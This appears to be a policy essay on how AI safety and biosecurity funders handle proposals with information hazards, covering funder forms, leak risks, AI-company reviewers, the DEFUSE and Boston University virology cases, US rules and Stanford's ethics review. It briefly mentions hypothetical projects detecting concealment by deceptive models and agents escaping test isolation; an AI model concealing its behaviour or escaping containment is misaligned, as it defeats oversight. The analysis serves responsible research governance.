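AI research agents could change how much harm a brief hint does. Lewis and colleagues note that information becomes more hazardous as the techniques needed to use it become cheaper. An agent that can write code and run experiments makes an idea easier to test, so a one-sentence warning might be enough for someone to start. But the same agent might find the idea without the warning. The table uses invented figures to show how these effects could combine for Project A. Each cell gives the chance that a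 developer uses the trick after reading a hint, the chance without one, and the difference.

| Developer | Without research agents | With research agents |
|---|---|---|
| Small team with little expertise | 5% − 0% = 5 points | 50% − 5% = 45 points |
| Competent team | 60% − 10% = 50 points | 85% − 40% = 45 points |
| Leading AI company | 90% − 70% = 20 points | 95% − 90% = 5 points |

In this example, agents make a hint much more dangerous when a small team has it, and less important to a leading company, which would probably find the trick anyway. Small teams spend less on training, so the change may matter little for Project A. It would matter more for a finding that one unskilled person could use to hurt others.

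A researcher could test this by giving one set of agents the description of her method and another set the same description plus the warning, then comparing how often each set finds the trick. She should run the model on her own computers, because using a company's online service would send the warning to an AI developer before the funder had seen it.

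## What funders ask, who reads the answers, and how well they are protected

In 2023 someone with an idea for an AI project asked the Long-Term Future Fund whether it had a policy on information hazards. The applicant feared the proposal could distract many people from AI safety, and wanted a reader who took AI safety much more seriously than other threats to humanity. The applicant did not mind if someone else took credit for the idea or profited from it.

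A fund manager replied that the managers were reasonably good at discretion, especially the permanent ones, since some guest managers were very new. But the fund had no processes or software that could prevent a breach with reasonably high confidence, whether from careless talk or a technical failure. The manager suspected the fund would be "a bad place to host such an evaluation" and offered to suggest someone else, probably at Open Philanthropy.

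The managers also guessed that everyone at the fund thought a catastrophe from AI was more likely than the alternatives, so the fund could offer the sympathetic reader the applicant had asked for. But it could not promise to keep the proposal secret. The managers were describing what the fund could guarantee, and did not mention any actual leak.

### Where the referrals lead

Manifund lets donors delegate budgets to individuals called regrantors, who choose which projects to fund. It publishes the names of the regrantor and the recipient, the project description, the amount and the regrantor's reasons. Manifund accepts that some grants are unsuitable for publication, and recommends making those through the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund or Open Philanthropy. An applicant with a hazardous idea could therefore go from Manifund to the Long-Term Future Fund, where a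 manager could then refer her to Open Philanthropy.

Those directions are now out of date. The Long-Term Future Fund closed in 2026, and its parent organisation, EA Funds, launched the Transformative AI Fund in its place. The new fund is "transparent by default", but if it agrees with a grantee that some work should stay private, it leaves the grant out of its public database and counts it only in aggregated reports. This protects the project after the fund has approved it. EA Funds did not announce a separate route for hazardous proposals, and its *Transformative AI Fund* gives applicants only a general contact address.

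The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose 2026 rounds distribute money from the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn, is harder for an independent researcher to use. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026), she must first have an agreement with a fiscal sponsor, an established organisation that receives the money on her behalf. Project A's researcher would therefore have to tell a sponsor something about her project before she applied. The fund also does not review proposals or project descriptions sent by email, so she probably could not send the harm description separately from the rest of her application.

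Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, asked for first applications of at most 500 words in its 2026 *Request for Proposals* for work on biosecurity. It said it would invite selected applicants to send more and might pass applications to its other teams. After the call closed in May, it asked people with further ideas to write to a general email address and warned that it would not reply to everyone.

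Coefficient Giving described no special route for dangerous proposals in that call, although biologists have worried about information hazards for longer than AI researchers have. Its AI safety programme may work differently. Its staff might well agree to a private conversation, but the applicant would have to think of asking. The short first stage gives her some protection, because nobody will expect her to explain Project A's trick in five hundred words, although that is more than enough space to reveal it.

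### What applicants have to say about harm

The AI Safety Fund, which AI companies and foundations set up in 2023, asked for more than the other funders. Its *RFP* (2024), a request for proposals on biological risks from AI, required applicants to describe safety protocols for the immediate risks of the research and for the possible effects of its findings. Applicants had to explain how they would store sensitive data and results, and who would have access. They also needed a procedure for recognising and managing security-sensitive findings, particularly unexpected ones.

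Project A's training trick was an unexpected finding of this kind. A researcher who had not yet discovered it could still have promised to consult a named adviser before sharing any result that made training cheaper. She would have told the fund what kind of harm might arise without revealing a mechanism.

A month later the fund repeated these requirements in another AI Safety Fund *RFP* (2024), on AI agents. The RFP would have covered Project B, so the Project B researcher would have had to write down how he meant to isolate the agents. A reviewer could then have asked about the open connection.

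Both calls also required a plan for getting feedback from the wider research community and favoured open release of the results unless the applicant could justify limiting access. An applicant with a hazardous method therefore has to plan for feedback while also justifying restrictions. For Project A, she could ask colleagues for feedback on the part that detects concealment and explain to the funder why she wants to restrict the rest, though that explanation would itself be a harm description.

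The Alignment Project, a fund led by the UK government's AI Security Institute, asked applicants for much less in its first stage. According to the institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, the 2025 first-stage form had fields for the problem and proposed solution, the deliverables and timeline, and the budget, but none for harms. The institute mentioned "potential risks and mitigation strategies" only when explaining how it would judge a project's feasibility. An applicant could easily take this to mean risks to the project, such as a delay in hiring. Applicants who wanted to report risks their research posed to other people could use the field for additional information.

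Shortlisted applicants then spent three or four weeks improving their proposals with a research sponsor, an expert from the UK AI Security Institute. According to the institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), sponsors could comment on a project's methods and potential risks. The sponsor did not sit on the panel that made the final assessment. These weeks would have been a good time to explain a hazard in person, but sponsors also reviewed the first-stage forms, so applicants had to decide what to write on them before they could have that conversation.

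The institute left several safety questions open. It said that projects investigating new threats were admissible if they were relevant to AI safety. Applicants were to mention any need for ethics approval, and the funders would decide case by case whether to release money before the approval and what limits, if any, to put on publication. The institute warned that venture capital investors might have different expectations from government funders. Project B applicants could request dedicated hardware for security or safety reasons.

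None of the published questions were about how to submit an idea that was itself dangerous. Someone who had asked might not have received a private answer, because the institute removed details of individual projects from questions and published general replies to be fair to all applicants.

The form in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Charity Funding Rolling Application*, since replaced, had no question about harms, though applicants also attached a longer document about their organisation and plans. The fund did require applicants to name any funders who had turned down the same or similar work, and to guess why. This helps against the unilateralist's curse, although applicants may never have heard the real reason.

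### How many people may read the answer

Funders describe the possible readers of an application in broad terms.

| Where the application goes | Who may read it | What limits further sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Advisors, affiliates, anyone enlisted to evaluate it, and other funders who might be interested | The fund needs permission to share it more widely |
| AI Safety Fund (2024 calls) | The fund's evaluators, and other philanthropists if the application is strong | The applicant can refuse to let other funders see it |
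| UK AI Security Institute (Alignment Project) | Research sponsors, an assessment panel and any funder in the coalition | The institute considers conflicts of interest from the first stage |
| Manifund | The regrantor, then the public if the project receives a grant | None on the project description |

At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the main 2026 round and its two special tracks have 12 evaluators in total, all of whom can assess every eligible application. If each has a 1% chance of leaking an application, the chance of at least one leak is 11%. The fund changes its evaluators every round and may also show an application to those in later rounds. A second group of 12 would raise the chance to 21%.

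Before that stage, an application normally needs approval from a "Speculator", one of a group of trusted people who make smaller, faster grants. Tallinn or a fund advisor chooses the Speculators, who may stay anonymous, so an applicant cannot always check whether one of them works for an AI company. The fund asks applicants about their preferences on sharing, so Project A's researcher could at least object to wider circulation.

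The older form made controlled access almost impossible. Applicants had to confirm that anyone could open every link they provided, and the fund warned that it would probably discard links that required permission. This rule makes sense for a budget or an organisation chart, which evaluators should be able to open without delay, but a researcher who had described potential harms in a restricted document would have had to remove the restriction or leave the description out.

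Some applications have gained new readers long after they were submitted. *Closing the LTFF*, which announced that the Long-Term Future Fund was shutting down, says the fund's managers had moved almost all applications, wherever they had permission, into a new shared system called Lightcone Commons. Several evaluators rank projects there, and each funder decides how much to rely on each evaluator. The funders in the first round include Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and several anonymous donors. Sharing applications this way helps applicants who want money from as many sources as possible, but a description of Project A written for one fund could reach people the researcher had never considered.

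Having fewer readers can also make it harder to judge a proposal well. The Long-Term Future Fund relied on part-time grantmakers who spent most of their time on technical research, policy or running organisations. They were better able than a generalist both to judge Project A and to use it. The Transformative AI Fund has a small full-time team, which should mean fewer readers who could use the idea, unless the team has to consult outside specialists.

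### When an AI company reads the proposal

With Project A, the reader may be the person who would use the information, whereas for most hazards a funder mainly worries that a reader will pass it to someone else.

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project let each funder in the coalition review and score full applications by its own criteria. In 2025 the institute named Anthropic and Amazon Web Services among the supporters, and by August 2026 the institute's *The Alignment Project* also listed OpenAI and Microsoft. These companies train large models or provide the computing for them, and any company that pays for training would benefit if training became cheaper.

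Such a reviewer might also judge the project differently, because a company may see advancing AI capabilities as a second reason to pay for the work, while a charity sees it as a harmful side effect. As with any self-interested funder, a majority vote would correct this bias less well than it corrects random mistakes.

An applicant might even be tempted to advertise the trick. The institute wanted projects with practical uses and encouraged applicants to consider the needs of industry and regulators. It meant needs related to developing AI safely, but a proposal that promised to catch deceptive models and also cut training costs could look particularly practical.

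The institute said it would consider conflicts of interest to ensure fair assessment. Such checks usually screen for reviewers who might favour a friend or punish a rival. A company researcher who had never met the applicant could pass one and still have a strong interest in her idea. For Project A, the institute would also have to ask whether the reviewer's employer could use the mechanism.

The figures invented earlier for Project A give a rough idea of how much this matters. A leading AI company had a 70% chance of using the trick without a hint and a 90% chance with one. Suppose the company's use of the trick would cause a harm of 20, the same as a leak. A reviewer who is certain to tell colleagues then adds an expected loss of 4, about as much as 22 ordinary readers who each have a 1% chance of leaking. If the reviewer has only a 10% chance of telling them, the expected loss is 0.4,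 about the same as for two ordinary readers.

A company employee could be an acceptable reader if the company keeps its reviewers apart from the teams that train its models and the reviewer takes that separation seriously. The funder would need written promises from both the company and the reviewer. It would also have to consider what the reviewer learns without meaning to, since a good idea can influence a reviewer's own work even if they try to set it aside.

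Such a reader might also know that the company already uses the trick, in which case the company would learn little from Project A's warning. But the company's secrecy might prevent the employee from saying so.

A similar question arises about who runs the AI Safety Fund. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic partners among its backers. The Meridian Institute, a separate organisation, administered the money at first. It announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body, has managed the fund directly since.

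In its 2024 calls, the fund described itself as independent of its funders and said that critical views of them would not disqualify a proposal. This protects applicants who want to criticise an AI company, but it does not address whether company employees can read their proposals. The forum's management of the fund does not necessarily give those employees access, but an applicant who had trusted Meridian with a description of potential harms would have reason to ask again who can read it.

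Manifund also depends on people from AI companies. In its appeal for the 2026 programme, it wrote that many of its best regrantors had been "lab employees", and invited them to add some of their own money to the budgets they manage. An applicant knows which regrantor she is approaching, so she can more easily check where that person works. She could discuss Project A with one regrantor and stop there if the conversation went badly. If it went well, Manifund would publish the project description and the regrantor's reasons for funding it.

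A funder that publishes its projects can still support work on dangerous subjects. In January 2024, a Manifund regrantor gave $190,000 towards a set of 3,600 questions that test whether AI models have hazardous knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks. Manifund could describe the project's purpose publicly without revealing anything dangerous. Project A is more difficult to publish safely because even its ordinary description contains a clue.

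### What the funders' promises cover

Most of these rules limit whom a funder will deliberately share an application with. They do not cover how securely the funder stores it, who inside the organisation can open it, or when it will be deleted. The AI Safety Fund required applicants to explain how they would secure sensitive data throughout their projects, but did not say in its calls how it would secure their proposals.

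A promise of confidentiality also depends on whether the fund and its staff remain in place. Of the funds considered here, the Long-Term Future Fund has closed and the AI Safety Fund has changed managers. The Alignment Project's future is uncertain. In March 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* said that applications would probably reopen that summer. By August, the institute thought it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, although it expected to offer other academic grants. A researcher who tells a grant officer about a hazard in confidence should therefore ask what will happen to the notes if the officer leaves or the fund closes.

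A grant's terms can also give others rights to the results. Under the Alignment Project, grantees own what they develop, but they must give the project a free, worldwide licence to use it, which the project can extend to others. The institute does not say in its summary of the terms who those others might be. If they could include companies in the coalition, Project A's researcher might keep the mechanism out of her proposal and still have to hand it over at the end. She could ask to exclude it, but the institute described the funding agreement as typically not negotiable.

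Applicants often learn little from disclosing a harm. The Alignment Project gave no individual feedback to unsuccessful applicants, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gives none to those it does not recommend. If either rejected Project A because of the training trick, the researcher would not find out whether the reviewers thought the danger was real. She would have exposed the idea to more people without learning whether she should abandon it, and she might then submit it to another funder.

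For now, an applicant with a project like A should keep the mechanism out of the written application until the funder has named a reader and that reader's employer, and has agreed what will happen to any record of the conversation. The researcher on Project B doesn't need to arrange any of this.

### Asking for numbers instead of mechanisms

A funder can also reduce the danger by changing its questions. In *Request for Proposals*, Binder and Snyder-Beattie (2022) explained how Open Philanthropy wanted researchers to estimate the chance of a biological catastrophe. They advised against "threat assessment", which meant investigating the ways someone could cause one. They thought this could sometimes be valuable, but that the information hazards usually outweighed the benefits.

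They asked instead for base rates, which are estimates of how often comparable events have happened. For example, researchers could count how often states and terrorist groups have sought weapons of mass destruction, or how often state laboratories have had leaks. They also suggested estimating how often state secrets get out, which would help a funder judge realistically how likely information is to leak from its own readers.

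To show how such numbers would help, Binder and Snyder-Beattie described an imaginary scientific paper that accidentally outlines a biological agent able to kill hundreds of millions of people. In one version, making the agent takes ten biologists with doctorates, two years and $10 million. In the other, a single biologist could make it in two years for $1 million. Open Philanthropy wanted to know how likely someone would be to create and release the agent in any given year. Nobody had to identify the agent, because the estimate depended only on the people, time and money needed to make it.

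The call was about the overall level of risk, but a funder could ask applicants similar questions about their own projects. For Project A, it could ask how much cheaper training might become, how much skill and money a developer would need to use the method, and how soon somebody else would probably discover it. The researcher could answer all of these questions without explaining the mechanism.

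The answers would depend on the applicant's judgement, which could be biased because she wants the grant. A vetted reader who knew the mechanism could check her figures and give the funder corrected ones. For Project B, numbers would be a poor substitute for the details. The funder could use a record of past accidents to estimate how often agents escape from their tests, but someone would still have to look at the network plan to find the open connection.

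## What has happened when a funder was not told

Even a well-worded question about hazards helps little if the applicant doesn't report them. The best-documented examples come from virology. In 2018 a Pentagon agency received a proposal that dismissed its most serious hazard in a few words. In 2022 a US health agency learned from media coverage about an experiment using tools it had helped pay for. In both cases the researchers said the rules on dangerous research did not apply to their work.

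### The DEFUSE proposal

In March 2018 EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit that studied diseases passing from animals to people, asked the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) for $14.2 million. Its proposal, *Project DEFUSE*, was to collect bat coronaviruses related to SARS and insert their spike proteins, which the viruses use to enter cells, into two other bat viruses. The team would then test whether the resulting chimeric viruses made humanized mice ill.

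Such experiments can amount to gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or greater abilities. EcoHealth said in a parenthesis that the work was exempt from dual-use and gain-of-function concerns because the team would build on bat viruses and not on SARS itself.

DARPA's programme manager, James Gimlett, disagreed. In his review, which the Department of Defense (2024) released under freedom-of-information law, he acknowledged that the team had discussed risks to public health and animal safety. But he wrote that it "does not mention or assess" the risks of gain-of-function and dual-use research, which he thought the project might involve. The team had mentioned these risks, but only to say that they did not apply.

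DARPA turned the proposal down. Gimlett's review does not support the claim in the Washington Examiner's *Daszak’s coronavirus grant was rejected by Pentagon over ‘gain of function’ concerns* that this hazard was the reason. The reasons he gave before his recommendation include the lack of any discussion of regulatory and ethical issues, and doubts about whether the proposed vaccines would protect against the many coronaviruses in bat caves. He raised gain-of-function research afterwards, saying that if DARPA found more money, the contract would need a plan for managing the dual-use risk and communicating the results responsibly. He found several parts of the project very interesting, so the only consequence of the omission for EcoHealth might have been an extra clause in the contract.

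The proposal became public in 2021, when DRASTIC, an online group investigating the origin of COVID-19, published papers from an anonymous source. DRASTIC's *Project DEFUSE* (2021) accuses EcoHealth of trying to bypass the US rules on such research.

The campaign group U.S. Right to Know later obtained earlier drafts of the proposal. In its *American scientists misled Pentagon on research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology*, a critic objects that the applicants seem to have considered changing the experiments and safety precautions in secret. Under the final proposal, work with bats and mice would be done at the second-highest of four biosafety levels, at any of four laboratories, including one in Wuhan. The proposal apparently gave no level for risky work in cell cultures.

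The drafts show what the applicants considered, but because DARPA refused to fund them, nobody can check what they would have done. The drafts do show a limit on what a reviewer can catch. Gimlett could recognise a hazard in an experiment the team described, but he could not have known about a plan to run that experiment elsewhere with weaker precautions unless someone told him.

EcoHealth also reported late on a project that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) did fund. According to U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, EcoHealth's partners in Wuhan made two chimeric viruses in September 2015. EcoHealth told the NIH about nine months later, in a progress report that was a month late. The NIH let further experiments go ahead.

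The threat of a serious penalty came much later. The US Department of Health and Human Services' *Action Referral Memorandum for the Debarment of Dr. Peter Daszak* (2025) concerns excluding EcoHealth's president from federal funding. It deals with the NIH grant, not DEFUSE. The records it lists include letters from the summer of 2016.

### The Boston University experiment

In October 2022, scientists at Boston University posted a draft paper about a chimeric coronavirus. They had put the spike protein of the Omicron variant into the original COVID-19 virus to find out why Omicron caused milder disease. In a strain of mice unusually sensitive to the virus, the original virus killed all the infected mice, the chimera killed 80%, and Omicron killed none.

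The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of the NIH that funds such work, had given the researchers grants. CIDRAP's *Lab-made SARS-CoV-2 study prompts gain-of-function questions* reports that an official complained that their initial application did not precisely specify the experiment. Emily Erbelding, who directed the relevant NIAID division, said the agency would have wanted to discuss the experiment in advance. Live Science's *Lab-made COVID-19 hybrid sparks controversy* quotes her as saying that NIAID could then have referred it to a federal committee if it met the definition of an enhanced pathogen with pandemic potential.

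Boston University replied that it "did not have an obligation to disclose this research", according to CBS News' *NIH probes whether Boston University COVID experiments should have triggered review*. Its reasons were that NIH money had paid only for tools and platforms, and that the chimera was less dangerous than the original virus, so there had been no gain of function.

Whether the second reason holds depends on which virus the chimera is compared with. It was weaker than the original virus but much deadlier to mice than Omicron. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch called the experiments "unquestionably" gain-of-function, but noted that the term also covers many harmless experiments. The university also had some precedent, since scientists at the Food and Drug Administration had made similar chimeras that summer, and their internal committees had decided that no federal review was necessary.

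The university's biosafety committee and the city's public health commission had approved the Boston scientists' research. However, CBS News reports that the commission received the protocol it approved in March 2020, well over a year before Omicron appeared. The commission said it was reviewing the application again.

During the argument about money, Lauer (2022) wrote on behalf of the NIH to ask why the paper acknowledged five NIH grants if the agency had not funded the work. Waters (2022) replied for the university that three of the five should not have been acknowledged. One of those three had helped pay for a system for building variants of the virus, which the scientists then used to make the chimera. Waters argued that the experiment still fell outside that grant, which was for studying a different viral protein. Waters said the other two acknowledgements could stay because those grants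 had paid for laboratory instruments.

Judging by the university's letter, the scientists agreed only to correct the acknowledgements section. *Nature* published the finished study in January 2023. *NEIDL Researchers Discover New SARS-CoV-2 Weak Spot* (2023), in the university's magazine, The Brink, names Boston University as the funder. The NIH does not appear to have published a ruling on whether the experiment needed federal review.

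The laboratory's director admitted that the guidelines were not completely clear. Offord, in *US Agency to Look into Project on Modified Coronavirus*, quotes him as saying, "It is a murky world." Judging by the letters, the researchers were less hiding a hazard than relying on a boundary between grants that their funder had never drawn clearly.

### How the US rules changed

When both disputes arose, federal review of the riskiest virus research depended on a 2017 framework. *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, published by ASPR, the office in charge, lists only four projects that went through it. Critics cited in Reason (2025) think funders failed to refer experiments that needed review. The low count does not prove this, because the framework defined the research it covered narrowly and nobody knows how many projects should have been reviewed.

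The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) was meant to replace that framework starting in May 2025. It listed agents and nine worrying outcomes, such as making a pathogen resistant to treatment, and required stricter review for pathogens that might cause a pandemic. Scientists had to check their own proposals against these criteria and notify the funding agency and their institution if a project might qualify. A committee of at least five people at the institution then checked the assessment and drafted a plan to reduce the risk. The agency had to approve the plan before the experiments could begin.

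That same month, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and called for a new policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that the order also required a strategy for research conducted without federal money.

The replacement came on 20 July 2026, in the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). It bans federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and that seeks, or has a substantial risk of, any of seven outcomes. The harm can include an information hazard. One of the seven outcomes is making a biological agent more harmful, which covers creating mirror organisms. Research that only has the potential for such an outcome can receive federal funding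 after an independent federal body reviews it.

| | 2024 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the first assessment | The scientist | The scientist |
| What a scientist who sees no hazard must do | Nothing further, unless the agency asks | Sign a statement to that effect before applying |
| Who checks that answer | The agency, if it chooses | The institution and the agency, with random audits of up to 25% a year |
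| Maximum funding penalty | Loss of current and future federal funding, with no stated period | Loss of current funding and up to five years' ineligibility |
| Work paid for with other money | Institutions with federal funding oversee it and report the number of studies, where agencies can require this | Institutions with federal funding report it to their main federal funder each year |

The important change is that the "no" is signed. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes an opinion article in which the NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, wrote that "researchers, institutions and funders will be held accountable" for reporting high-risk research.

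The audits are a weaker deterrent than they might seem. Even if the federal body audits a random quarter of these statements every year and never misses a hazard, a single false statement has a 75% chance of escaping audit. A scientist who signs one a year for three years has a 58% chance of facing at least one audit. An honest "yes" can lead to a review of about 90 days or a refusal. But random audits could also be used to estimate how often scientists miss or conceal a hazard. Both virology cases are known only because of a leak or a news story, so they are weak evidence of how most applicants behave.

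The new rules might not have alerted NIAID to the Boston experiment beforehand. The university would have had to evaluate it, but an annual report on privately funded work could have reached the agency after the experiment was over. The policy also bans federal funding for life sciences research in countries of concern, so DEFUSE could not get federal money for its work in China if the government puts China on that list.

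As of early October 2026, much of this system does not yet exist. Agencies have until mid-October to set up the independent review body the policy requires. In *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH promises guidance within 120 days of the policy, by mid-November. Research that NIH has flagged as potentially dangerous stays on hold until the agency's own requirements are ready.

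### When silence is misrepresentation

Leaving a hazard out of a grant application is not necessarily misrepresentation in law. That depends largely on what the funder asked and what else the applicant wrote.

The main civil statute for US federal money is the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from someone who knowingly makes a false claim for payment. The falsehood must be material, meaning that it could influence the decision to pay. Recklessness about the truth counts as knowledge, but an honest failure to notice a hazard does not. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a claimant may be liable if it describes the service it provided but omits that it broke an important rule in providing it.

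The U.S. Government's 2026 policy makes such a case easier to bring by requiring grant recipients to confirm that their compliance is material, as the Act defines the term, to the government's decisions to pay. This confirmation would not settle a lawsuit, because the Court also held in *Escobar* that the government cannot make a requirement material simply by labelling it so. The policy's administrative penalties go further than the Act in one respect, since a scientist who has not lied can still lose funding for failing to recognise that a project has unexpectedly become dangerous.

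Private foundations in the United States cannot use the False Claims Act to recover their own money, so they rely on contract and fraud law, which varies by state. People negotiating generally do not have to volunteer everything they know, but they may not give false answers or misleading half-truths. They usually have to correct an earlier statement if they learn it was wrong while the other side is still relying on it. A foundation can create a broader duty by requiring grantees to report hazards in the grant agreement. In England, the Fraud Act 2006 covers both public and private money. It makes it a crime to dishonestly withhold information for gain, but only if the person had a legal duty to disclose it.

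Project A's researcher would probably not misrepresent anything by leaving the training trick off the Alignment Project's first-stage form, which had no field for harm to others. But in its 2024 calls, the AI Safety Fund asked applicants how they would handle the possible effects of their findings. If she knew about the trick and described only lesser effects, she would be telling a half-truth. She could avoid this by telling the fund about the trick in stages.

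### What carries over to alignment research

Alignment researchers have no agreed list of hazardous experiments. The Boston case suggests that a list would be of limited help unless it also specified a baseline for comparison. Suppose a funder asks whether Project A could make training cheaper. The researcher might answer "no" because her method saves no more than the one Shi and colleagues have already published, while a funder comparing it with what most developers do today would say "yes". Both answers are honest, so the form has to specify which baseline to use.

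The argument over the NIH grants could easily recur too. Suppose a foundation pays for Project A's reading method, and a year later the researcher discovers the training trick on her own computer and at her own expense. By the university's reasoning, she would not have to tell the foundation. The foundation could prevent this by asking her, in the grant agreement, to report until a set date any hazardous uses of what it helped to build.

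Grant conditions still apply only to people who want the grant. In *The Republic of Science Grants*, Bloomfield argues that science funders have strengths as regulators of dangerous research, such as expertise and flexibility, but lack jurisdiction over all of it. A university that breaks the federal rules may lose money for many laboratories, but an alignment researcher whom one foundation turns away can apply to another or work without a grant.

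The US system also relies on an official at the scientist's institution to certify each application and a committee to examine the difficult ones. An independent researcher has neither, so her own answer may be the only one the funder receives.

That makes it more important for someone at the funder to understand the experiment. Gimlett spotted the hazard in DEFUSE despite the applicants' assurance, because they had described what they meant to do with the viruses. A reviewer with some experience of AI agents could do the same for Project B, even if its researcher wrote that the tests carried no risk, as long as the proposal included the network plan. Project A would need a specialist, and even a specialist might not notice the trick if the researcher left out the readings that reveal unneeded training examples.

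## Review before the money is granted

Checks like Gimlett's can become routine if a funder requires a funding-stage review, in which it releases no money until someone has examined a project's risks. Stanford University has done this for some of its AI grants since 2020.

### How Stanford reviews AI proposals

Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe the first year of Stanford's Ethics and Society Review. They set it up with the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which gives grants to Stanford researchers. Most AI research at Stanford never goes before an ethics board, but researchers often need money, so the organisers made the review a condition of the grants.

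Applicants add a statement of about a page to their proposal, describing risks to the society the research is meant for, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. Stanford University's *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement* recommends following each risk with a principle for reducing it and a commitment that applies the principle to the project. For example, one risk might be that an employer uses a sensing algorithm to watch its staff. The principle might be that people should control any device that monitors them, and the researchers might commit to keeping all the data on the user's own device.

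The organisers of Stanford's review began asking for commitments after early applicants named risks and then argued that those risks were unlikely. EcoHealth dismissed gain-of-function concerns in much the same way. Stanford's form would have required EcoHealth to explain what it would do about them.

HAI first judges the proposals on merit and sends the panel only those it wants to fund. The panelists are professors from departments such as computer science, medicine, philosophy and sociology. At least two panelists read each proposal, one from the proposal's broad field and one with a different perspective. They write comments for the applicants and privately rate how concerned they are from 1 to 5.

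The panel meets to discuss the proposals that worry its members most. It clears some projects and asks the other applicants to respond. Its chairs then work with those applicants on a plan. According to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*, the panel's exchange with researchers takes one to two weeks. If the panel and the researchers cannot agree, HAI's leadership decides.

### Results from the first 41 proposals

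In its first year, the panel reviewed six large grants and 35 smaller seed grants. It asked for a response from all six large projects and from ten of the seed projects (29%), three of which went through more than one round. It eventually supported all 41.

The organisers surveyed the seed grant recipients, and researchers from 23 of the 35 projects replied. All of them were willing to go through the review again (95% confidence interval 87–100%), although 37% of those whom the panel had simply cleared would do so only if they had to. The review had influenced the project's design for 58% of respondents, though with so few replies the 95% confidence interval runs from 37% to 77%.

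In interviews, four of 16 researchers named a specific change they had made. One had rethought the main research question to put privacy first. Six others expected the review to shape projects that had barely begun.

The table shows how many of the 35 seed proposals raised each of the most common issues. The panel's column counts only issues that the applicants had not mentioned.

| Issue | Raised by applicants | Added by the panel |
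|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative data, participants or users | 18 | 6 |
| Matters for an ordinary ethics board | 14 | 6 |
| Too little involvement of affected people | 13 | 8 |
| Dual use | 10 | 8 |
| Harm to society | 10 | 5 |
| Harm to particular groups | 7 | 11 |

Panel members raised at least one new issue on 26 of the 35 projects, which supports Esvelt's view that outsiders notice what applicants miss. They suggested ways to reduce a risk on only six projects. Some researchers complained that the comments gave little idea of how serious each issue was. Project A's researcher would need that judgement most, because she already knows what the harm is.

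Nobody measured whether the review reduced harm. Bernstein and colleagues did not know how the researchers had thought about ethics beforehand, and a few researchers had applied partly because the programme included the review. The panel supported every project in its first year, although at least one member had wanted to veto several, so that year provides no evidence about how the panel would handle a project it ought to stop.

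Some of the commitments were fairly weak. One team wanted to detect stress at work, which could help oppressive employers monitor their staff. After two rounds of discussion, the researchers agreed to explain the system's privacy protections in all their papers, but a company that built its own version could ignore those protections. Another team, working on satellite-style sensing, argued that authoritarian states already had the resources to build similar models. Panel members replied that naming a possible misuse does nothing to prevent it, but they cleared the project without requiring an answer.

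The first year provides even less evidence about catastrophic or secret hazards. Bernstein and colleagues sorted the issues into 14 categories, and none was about making AI systems more powerful. They accept that the panel "will not be an oracle" and may approve something that later proves harmful.

### The review's later record

By November 2024, the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers, covering $67 million in funding. These figures come from a letter to the National Science Foundation by people who run the review (Stanford HAI, 2024). Bias was the most common risk, appearing in 80% of projects, followed by deliberate misuse at 61% and worsening inequality at 60%. The letter says that the panel tells the funder when no feasible precaution is enough, but not how often this has happened.

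In one case in the letter, researchers wanted to build an algorithm that predicts whether new chemicals are toxic. While using the examples on the form to write their statement, they realised that someone could use the algorithm to design poisons. They promised to publicise its proper uses and monitor how people used it, and the panel encouraged them to do more. The researchers then consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate, and came back to the panel for help. In response, the panel started work on guidelines for preventing misuse of AI in biomedicine.

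In this case, a short form with good examples led the applicants to notice a danger they had apparently not considered. But they also discussed it with many people, which may have been reasonable for a general worry about toxic chemicals but would be a bad way to seek advice about Project A's mechanism.

The review is still running. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants*, which offer up to $75,000, required a one-page statement with proposals due on 18 August 2026. The statement is the third page of the proposal, so anyone who receives the whole file can read it. Only Stanford faculty members can lead a project, which excludes independent researchers.

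### Why ordinary ethics boards miss this work

University ethics boards, called institutional review boards in the US, protect the people researchers study. Under the Common Rule, the US regulations that govern them, a board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". Boards generally take this to mean that harm to society is outside their remit. Microsoft's research ethics programme has a broader remit, but Bernstein and colleagues found this to be rare.

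Project A has no human participants, so a board would probably not review it. Even if it did, the Common Rule would require it to ignore any harm that could follow from cheaper training.

Neither kind of review covers the harm that Project B could do to strangers while it is running. Under Stanford's instructions, the ethics board handles risks to participants during a study, and a separate panel considers what happens after the research leaves the laboratory. The strangers are not participants, and the harm to them would not come from later use of the results. A funder that copied Stanford's form would therefore need to add a question about accidents that affect outsiders.

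Independent researchers usually have no ethics board. Some could pay a commercial one, but it would apply the same rules about human subjects.

In Germany, the national academy of sciences and the German Research Foundation encourage research institutions to set up committees for work with security risks, according to Leopoldina's *Joint Committee on the Handling of Security-Relevant Research*. Leopoldina reports that these committees discussed 124 cases between 2016 and 2023, or about 15 a year across the country. They can consider misuse that an ordinary board would ignore, but a researcher without an institution still has no committee to ask.

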